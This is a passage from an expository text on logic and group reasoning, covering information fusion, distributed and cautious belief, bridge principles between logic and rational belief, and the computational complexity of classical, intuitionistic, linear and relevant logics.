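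- **Commutativity:** (x · y) · z is the same as (x · z) · y. Ann has no opinion of a new colleague and tends to accept the first strong opinion she hears. Cathy likes him and David does not, so Ann's opinion depends on which of them she talks to first.
- **Associativity:** x · (y · z) is the same as (x · y) · z. Cathy has read that Ms. X, Bob's favourite politician, took money from a man involved in organized crime. If Cathy tells Bob and Bob then talks to Ann, Ann never hears about the money, because Bob does not believe the story and does not pass it on. If Ann talks to Bob and then to Cathy, she comes to believe it.

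Ann's change of mind about David resembles withdrawing the conclusion that Tweety flies. The logic allows fusions in which she drops a belief, but it does not determine which belief she drops.

Bob's refusal to believe the story shows what the conditional means in these models. Let M be "Ms. X took the money". Cathy's state supports M, but the fusion of Bob's state with hers does not, so Bob's state fails to support M ⊸ M. In the Routley–Meyer semantics, q ⊸ q also fails in some situations, and here the failure has an ordinary explanation, since Bob does not accept M just because somebody tells him.

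### Who talks to whom

Punčochář and Sedlár write a ∗ b for the scenario in which a hears from b. In (a ∗ b) ∗ c, Ann hears from Bob and then from Cathy. In a ∗ (b ∗ c), Bob hears from Cathy before Ann hears from Bob. The formula □_G A means that, after scenario G, the person named first in G has information that supports A.

These formulas let people reason about conversations that have not happened. If David believes that Ann thinks he is honest but would change her mind after talking to Bob, he has a reason to keep them apart. If a team leader sees that Ann can learn what she needs from Cathy alone, the leader does not need to send her to Bob first.

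The main rule for □ is that if the logic proves A ⊗ B ⊸ C, it also proves

□_G A & □_H B ⊸ □_{G∗H} C

Porello's multiplicative principle for coalitions is similar to G ∗ H, but it records only who supported A and who supported B. G ∗ H also records the order and grouping of the conversations.

Punčochář and Sedlár prove that this logic is sound and complete for their models, for inferences from premises as well as laws of logic. Their basic system adds rules for □ to a very weak version of the Lambek calculus in which even the grouping of premises matters. The same method gives completeness for many stronger logics.

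The standard account is the special case in which states are sets of worlds, common content is union, fusion is intersection, 1 is the set of all worlds and 0 is the empty set. All four omitted properties then hold, & and ⊗ mean the same, and □_G A means that the people named in G have distributed knowledge of A, regardless of the order in which they speak.

This special case also shows why the models require the outcome of a conversation only to extend the fusion of what the two sides had before it, not to equal that fusion. Suppose that p is false only in world v. In world w₁ Hugo leaves v open and Iris rules it out, and in w₂ Iris leaves v open and Hugo rules it out. In either world, the two of them together know p, so a state that leaves open whether w₁ or w₂ is actual supports the claim that they know p together. But according to that state, Hugo may leave v open, and so may Iris. The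 set of worlds Hugo may leave open and the set Iris may leave open therefore both contain v, so their intersection does too, and the fusion does not support p.

Ann's habit of accepting the first opinion is harder to represent than it looks in the example. Because fusion distributes over common content, if one state extends another, it still does after we fuse both with the same third state. Suppose Ann forms a low opinion of the new colleague after talking to David and loses no earlier information, so that her new state extends her old one. If her old state fused with Cathy's supports "he is likeable", then so does her new state fused with Cathy's. This means Ann cannot simply keep David's opinion and ignore Cathy's.

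A listener who always adopts the latest opinion causes no such difficulty. The models can also accommodate Ann, because the fusion may leave the question open and the outcome of the conversation may support more than the fusion. But then the fusion does not explain why her first opinion lasts.

### Pooling only among people who agree

Other logicians keep classical logic and change whose information the group combines. In *Cautious Distributed Belief* (2022), Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes consider subgroups whose members' beliefs are compatible but would stop being so if anyone else in the group joined. Each such subgroup pools its information by intersection, and the whole group *cautiously* believes what every one of these subgroups believes.

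Suppose three witnesses describe a thief:

| | Wore a hat? | Wore gloves? |
|---|---|---|
| Witness 1 | yes | no |
| Witness 2 | no opinion | yes |
| Witness 3 | yes | no opinion |

Witnesses 1 and 2 disagree about the gloves, so each forms a subgroup alone, and together they have no cautious belief about the hat or the gloves. When witness 3 joins, the subgroups become witnesses 1 and 3, and witnesses 2 and 3. Both subgroups believe that the thief wore a hat, so the whole group does too, but it still has no belief about the gloves.

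The group's cautious beliefs are inconsistent only if every member's beliefs are inconsistent. If all the members' beliefs are true, cautious belief is the same as ordinary distributed belief. Monotonicity fails, since witness 2 believes that the thief wore gloves but the group does not.

This method has two drawbacks. First, it separates people rather than beliefs, so a conflict on one subject blocks pooling on every other. With only witnesses 1 and 2, the disagreement about the gloves stops the group from using witness 1's information about the hat, which witness 2 does not dispute. Second, the group may cautiously believe something without cautiously believing that it does, even if every member who believes something also believes that she believes it. Ordinary distributed belief, by contrast, preserves this awareness of one's own beliefs but not consistency.

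*Variations on distributed belief* (2024), by the same three logicians, adds *bold* belief, which requires the support of only one compatible subgroup. The group of witnesses boldly believes that the thief wore gloves and also that he did not. Like Kyburg's believer, it does not conjoin these beliefs, and it never believes a contradiction as a single proposition because no compatible subgroup does.

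*Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini 2025) measures how firmly a pooled belief is supported, which the work above does not. It merges the members' stated beliefs and grades a conclusion by how much information we could remove from the merged collection without losing that conclusion. A conclusion that rests on one witness's report therefore scores lower than one that several reports establish independently.

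### Pooling evidence

*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) also keeps classical logic, but its groups share evidence instead of beliefs. A piece of evidence is a set of possible worlds, and two consistent pieces can be combined by intersection. Someone believes a proposition if she has evidence for it that is consistent with every other piece of evidence she has, including the combined pieces. If that evidence is also true, she knows the proposition. The same definition of belief, applied to all the members' pooled evidence, gives the group's beliefs.

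Their example is a murder trial. Charles is guilty if he carried out the killing or intended it, and in fact he did both. The jury's foreperson and the detective have heard different evidence:

| | Did he do it? | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreperson | no: a friend gives him an alibi (false) | yes: he had asked about collecting life insurance (true) |
| Detective | yes: a drunk witness saw him (true) | no: he produced love letters to his wife (forged) |

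The alibi does not conflict with the evidence of intent, so the foreperson has unchallenged evidence that Charles is guilty. That evidence is true, so she knows he is guilty. The detective also knows this from the witness. But when they share all their evidence, the false alibi and the forged letters combine into a story in which Charles is innocent. This story conflicts with all the evidence for his guilt, so neither still believes he is guilty. So a group can fail to believe something that every member knew.

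Methods that pool beliefs give different results. The foreperson believes that Charles intended the killing but did not carry it out, and the detective believes that he carried it out but did not intend it. If their beliefs were intersected, the group would believe everything. Under the cautious definition, the group would believe that he is guilty, because both members do.

Earlier writers treated the loss of monotonicity as an objection to pooling evidence and proposed definitions that preserve monotonicity. Baltag and colleagues defend the loss, and prove that the group believes exactly what each member would believe after they all shared their evidence. They argue that people cannot share only what they know, because people cannot tell which of their beliefs are knowledge.

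This is a good defence for a jury, which ought to have doubts after hearing both sides. But the model gives every piece of evidence the same power to defeat others, so a forged letter counts for as much as a reliable witness. Courts reduce this problem with rules about admissible evidence, which had excluded both of the detective's items.

Under the weaker law that replaces monotonicity, the group knows something if a member knows it and the group believes it. Baltag and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for the knowledge and beliefs of individuals and of the whole group. Finding a complete set that also covers every smaller subgroup is an open problem.

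### The three voters

Of the three voters in the court case, only voter 1 accepts both coercion (A) and harm (B), while voter 2 denies B and voter 3 denies A. If they pooled their views instead of voting, the result would depend on the method:

| Method | What the group believes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, B, and "not both" |
| Intersection | everything |
| Cautious belief | A or B, but neither one in particular |
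| Bold belief | A, not A, B and not B, each separately |
| Shared evidence, if each voter has one piece of evidence for each answer | nothing about A or B |
| Fusion, if voter 1 always adopts the latest opinion | for voter 1, whatever the last speaker believes |

All three voters believe that A or B is true, but they lose this belief when they share their evidence. Voter 3's evidence against coercion is compatible with voter 2's evidence against harm, so all three now have to take seriously the possibility that the confession was neither coerced nor harmful.

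With fusion, voter 1 denies A if he hears voter 2 and then voter 3, and denies B if he hears them in the other order. Punčochář and Sedlár's logic allows this way of listening and many others, so it does not determine which speaker he should believe. We can use its theorems to work out what follows from the voters' information once we have specified who talks to whom and how each responds.

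## Classical, intuitionistic, linear and relevant logic as standards of rationality

Punčochář and Sedlár's logic does not determine which speaker voter 1 should believe. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that no logic can settle such a question by itself. Logic concerns relations between propositions, such as entailment, whereas reasoning is the process of forming and giving up beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* calls the problem of connecting logic to reasoning "Harman's challenge".

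### Must we accept every consequence?

The simplest connection is a rule that we ought to believe whatever our beliefs entail. Harman and others have raised several objections to it:

- Clara believes that it is Saturday and that the market opens on Saturdays. If she finds the market closed, she should give up one of these beliefs, not conclude that it is open.
- Every proposition entails itself. By the rule, we ought to believe whatever we already believe, even if we had no good reason to start believing it.
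- "I am wearing blue socks" entails "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly". Working out such consequences wastes time and memory.
- A consequence of the axioms of arithmetic might have no proof with fewer steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Nobody can have a duty to find it.
- Gwen believes each of the 400 claims in her book, but she should not believe that they are all true.

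Replacing classical logic with one of the others answers few of these objections. All four logics have A ⊢ A and a conditional that obeys modus ponens, so the first two objections stand. In linear and relevant logic, A still entails A ⊕ B, and proofs can still be too long for anyone to find. Only the preface objection loses some force, because in these two logics Gwen can infer the ⊗ conjunction of her separate claims but not their & conjunction.

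The philosopher John MacFarlane kept the logic and looked for a better rule. He classified what he called *bridge principles*, rules that link entailments to norms for belief, by three choices. An entailment may create an obligation, a permission or merely a reason. This norm may concern believing the conclusion, or only not disbelieving it. "Ought" may apply to the conclusion alone, to the whole conditional "if you believe the premises, you believe the conclusion", or to each half of that conditional separately. The choices give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles. Clara's case favours applying "ought" to the whole conditional, since she can then comply by giving up a premise.

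MacFarlane accepts strict obligations even in the preface case, where he thinks Gwen cannot meet all her obligations at once. Florian Steinberger prefers a weaker principle. If someone takes certain premises to entail C and has reason to consider C, she has *a reason* either to believe C or to give up a premise, but other reasons may outweigh it. This principle answers all five objections, but it makes logic only one consideration among many. *Consequence and normative guidance* (Steinberger 2017) also distinguishes the guidance that logic might give a reasoner from the standards by which others might assess her.

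Hartry Field's bridge principle uses degrees of belief. If A₁ to Aₙ entail C, our degree of belief in C should be at least

P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

This is the limit that governed Fay's and Gwen's conjunctions, extended to every valid argument, and weakening is again safe.

Contraction makes a difference, however. Suppose Ben is 90 per cent sure that "today is a holiday, and if today is a holiday the bank is shut". In classical and relevant logic, "the bank is shut" follows from one copy of this belief, so he should be at least 90 per cent sure of it. In linear logic, it follows only from two copies. If we count each copy as a premise, Field's principle requires him to be only 80 per cent sure that the bank is shut (0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8). That is too lenient, since the bank is shut in every situation in which Ben's belief is true. Field's principle therefore supports contraction when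 both copies stand for the same belief.

### Must we take a side on every question?

"A or not A" is a law of classical logic, but a classical reasoner need not believe either disjunct. A juror who has heard no evidence can accept that the defendant either did it or did not, and suspend judgment about which. Completeness, which requires believing one or the other, is a separate norm, and it suits a court that has to give an answer better than it suits a private person.

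Excluded middle is not a theorem of intuitionistic logic. Linear logic proves A ⅋ ¬A but not A ⊕ ¬A, and R proves both versions because contraction completes Gentzen's proof. An intuitionist who does not accept the law still cannot consistently deny it. Suppose ¬(A ∨ ¬A). If A were true, A ∨ ¬A would be true, so we must conclude ¬A. But then A ∨ ¬A is true, which contradicts the supposition. This argument uses the denial twice and so needs contraction, which is why a single denial of A ⊕ ¬A is consistent in linear logic.

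Intuitionistic negation is a poor model of votes for and against a proposition. Intuitionists define ¬A as A → ⊥, the claim that A leads to a contradiction. Suppose two members of a three-person committee vote against the proposition that a drug is safe, because the trials were too small. If the committee recorded ¬A, it would be claiming to have refuted the drug's safety, when its members only found the evidence insufficient. Intuitionistic negation also treats the two sides unequally, since a committee that votes down ¬A and records ¬¬A cannot infer A. For groups that want complete judgments, Porello suggests adding a second, "strong" negation.

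In classical, linear and relevant logic, ¬¬A is equivalent to A, so negation better matches a ballot on which a vote against ¬A counts as a vote for A. But the committee's difficulty remains. "The drug is not safe" is still a stronger claim than "we have not seen enough evidence", so a ballot needs a way to abstain whatever the logic. This option matters even more in linear logic, where a consistent person may have no consistent answer to give, as Ben's belief about the holiday showed.

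### Does one contradiction commit us to everything?

A contradiction entails every proposition in classical and intuitionistic logic, but not in linear or relevant logic. This looks like a strong reason to drop weakening. Gwen's 400 claims are classically inconsistent with her belief that the book contains an error, so by the simple rule she ought to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

The simple rule has already failed for other reasons, and better bridge principles do not lead to this conclusion. If "ought" applies to the whole conditional, Gwen can comply by giving up one of her claims. Field's principle does not require that. Her degrees of belief in the 401 claims add up to 400 × 0.99 + 0.982, or about 396.98. Subtracting 400 gives about −3, so the principle lets her doubt the claim about the moon as much as she likes. A defender of classical logic can therefore accept that contradictions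 entail everything and deny that people with contradictory beliefs ought to believe everything.

Relevant logic still has an advantage when someone has to treat inconsistent information as accepted, like Alice with the rain and the radio forecast. It distinguishes the conclusions that her information supports from those that would follow only from its inconsistency. A classical reasoner first has to find consistent parts of the information to reason from. But relevant logic gives up disjunctive syllogism for the extensional "or", which Ed needed to find his key.

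### Can we check for consistency?

People can follow a norm of consistency more easily if they can tell whether they meet it. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with the length of the input in the worst case. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that we can check quickly, and in *co-NP* if every "no" answer does. It is in *PSPACE* if the memory needed grows at most polynomially, even if the time grows exponentially. The "complete" problems in a class are its hardest. A problem is *undecidable* if no mechanical procedure always gives the right answer.

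Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) report in *Decision problems for propositional linear logic* that provability in classical propositional logic is co-NP-complete. Testing whether a collection of beliefs is consistent is therefore NP-complete. A list of truth values that makes all the beliefs true is a short certificate that they are consistent. Nobody knows of an equally short certificate for every inconsistent collection.

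Provability in intuitionistic logic is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas built only with "if". Schmitz (2014) cites this result in terms of typed programs in *Implicational Relevance Logic is 2-EXPTIME-Complete*. Testing consistency is only NP-complete, as in classical logic, because by Glivenko's theorem the same finite sets are inconsistent in both logics. An intuitionist may therefore have to work harder than a classical reasoner to find out what follows from her beliefs, but not to find out whether they are consistent.

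In MLL, by contrast, it is an *inconsistent* collection that always has a short certificate, because MLL proofs use each premise exactly once and are therefore short. Lincoln and colleagues proved that provability in MLL is in NP, and a 1991 list of results by Lincoln credits Max Kanovich with showing that it is NP-complete.

ALL is much easier, which follows from Porello's observation that every derivable sequent contains exactly two propositions. To test two propositions, we move all negations onto the letters and make a table of every part of the first against every part of the second. We fill it in from the smallest parts upwards, and each entry depends only on a few earlier ones. If the propositions have 50 parts each, the table has 2,500 entries. Twenty beliefs form 190 pairs, so we need at most 190 tables. The time grows only polynomially, which computer scientists usually consider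 efficient.

MALL combines the two fragments and is harder than either. Lincoln and colleagues proved that its provability problem is PSPACE-complete. Each rule, read upwards, leads to shorter sequents, so a proof search can examine one branch at a time and reuse its memory. The search can still take exponential time because it resembles a game. We choose which part of A ⊕ B to derive, but we must derive both parts of A & B, as though an opponent chose. Lincoln and colleagues used these choices to encode formulas with "there is" and "for every", and used the multiplicative connectives to keep the choices in order. The order matters because every truth value has one equal to it, but no single truth value equals both true and false.

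Lincoln and colleagues also proved that full propositional linear logic, with the marker !, is undecidable. Schmitz reports that Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that R is undecidable too.

A weaker logic can be harder to decide than a stronger one. It has fewer proofs, but we still have to determine which sequents have none. In a logic with weakening and contraction, the premises form a set, and cut-free proofs contain only subformulas of the final sequent. If there are ten subformulas, there are only 1,024 possible sets of premises, so a search will eventually repeat itself and can stop. When the number of copies matters, there are infinitely many possible multisets. Search still ends in MALL because sequents shrink at each step, but with !, a proof can copy some premises without limit.

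Lincoln and colleagues used these copies to simulate a computer. Seven copies of a letter store the number 7, and each instruction is a premise that adds or removes a copy. The marker ! lets the proof use an instruction any number of times, and an additive connective opens a second branch to check that a counter is at zero. The sequent has a proof exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can decide for every machine whether it does. With weakening the simulation would fail, because a proof could discard copies and make the count wrong. Alexei Kopylov proved in 1995 that full linear logic with weakening is decidable.

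R has contraction, so a proof search may duplicate any premise, but without weakening the proof must use every copy. Schmitz proved that deciding whether a formula is provable in the fragment of R with only "if" is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. Adding weakening to this fragment gives the corresponding fragment of intuitionistic logic, where the problem can be solved in polynomial space. Adding "and" to R's conditional instead makes the problem much harder. The whole of R is undecidable, but it becomes decidable without the distribution law.

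Logicians usually measure how hard it is to decide whether a formula is provable, and for MALL this problem is decidable. However, beliefs that we can use any number of times resemble extra axioms, and Buszkowski (2008), in *On the Complexity of Some Substructural Logics*, proves that what follows from such axioms in MALL is undecidable. The decidability result therefore applies only to a reasoner who keeps track of how many times she uses each premise.

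These are worst cases, and short lists of beliefs are usually easy to check in any of the logics. Even in an undecidable logic, a systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if one exists. But if the search has not yet found one, we may never know whether to stop. Such a logic is therefore a poor guide for a reasoner who wants to confirm that her beliefs are consistent, though other people can still use it to assess her once they have found a contradiction.

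The table puts the answers together. For linear and relevant logic, "yes" or "no" may depend on the connective.

| Logic | Is "A or not A" a law? | Do A and ¬A entail an unrelated B? | Does A entail "A or B"? | Testing what follows | Testing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | yes | yes | yes | co-NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Intuitionistic | no | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
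| MLL | yes | no | no | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| ALL | no | no | yes | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| MALL | ⅋ yes, ⊕ no | no | ⊕ yes, ⅋ no | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full linear | ⅋ yes, ⊕ no | no | ⊕ yes, ⅋ no | undecidable | undecidable |
| Relevant (R) | yes, both | no | ⊕ yes, ⅋ no | undecidable | undecidable |

Requiring robust consistency does not change the last column. In MLL, for example, a short certificate can include the inconsistent part along with the proof.

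### One logic for persons and groups, or two

Porello proposes letting voters reason classically but judging the majority by ALL, which holds individuals and groups to different standards. An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article counts against this. If two logics both preserve truth and one proves more, anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the stronger one. When A and B are true, so is "A and B", so a group that refuses to infer it misses a truth.

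A supporter of a single logic can add that if "both" has its ordinary meaning, the majority's verdicts on coercion, harm and "not both" cannot all be true. The verdicts' consistency in ALL therefore does not show that the Court might be right about everything. Some philosophers hold that logic defines thinking as the rules of chess define chess. A player who makes an illegal move is still playing chess if she takes it back when someone points it out. On this view, a court that saw nothing to correct in its three verdicts would be engaged in a different activity from its members.

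Supporters of separate logics for individuals and groups can reply that the argument from truth assumes true premises. When the three verdicts conflict, at least one is false, and a stronger logic lets more conclusions follow from the error. A person can also reconsider whichever belief seems weakest, while a group that votes on each question cannot drop a verdict without overruling a majority.

They can also draw on logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic is correct. JC Beall and Greg Restall define an argument as valid if its conclusion is true in every *case* in which its premises are true. Different kinds of case give classical, intuitionistic or relevant logic, and persons and groups might require different kinds. Field, another pluralist, thinks we choose logical norms by how well they serve our goals, and a court's goals differ from a private reasoner's.

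If groups have their own logic, individuals cannot simply adopt what a group accepts. A lower-court judge who believed all three of the Supreme Court's findings because the Court made them would be inconsistent by her own standard. She would have to leave one out, and ALL would not help her choose which. A supporter of a single classical logic, however, has to call the Court's record irrational even though no Justice reasoned badly, and ask the Court to change its procedure or its questions.

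Defenders of a single logic can soften this by giving persons and groups different bridge principles instead of different logics. Field's principle works for groups if we replace degrees of belief with shares of the vote. The arithmetic that linked the Justices' votes for A and for B to their votes for both extends to every classically valid argument, so a group's vote shares satisfy the principle whenever its members are consistent and answer every question. But a court has to turn shares into verdicts, and a threshold of one half brings the conflict back, as Fay's threshold did in the lottery.

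Defenders of a single logic can require full consistency of individuals' verdicts, but of groups' verdicts only the pairwise consistency that majority rule always ensures. Classical logic then remains the only logic, but a group cannot safely use it to reason from conflicting verdicts, as it could with linear logic.
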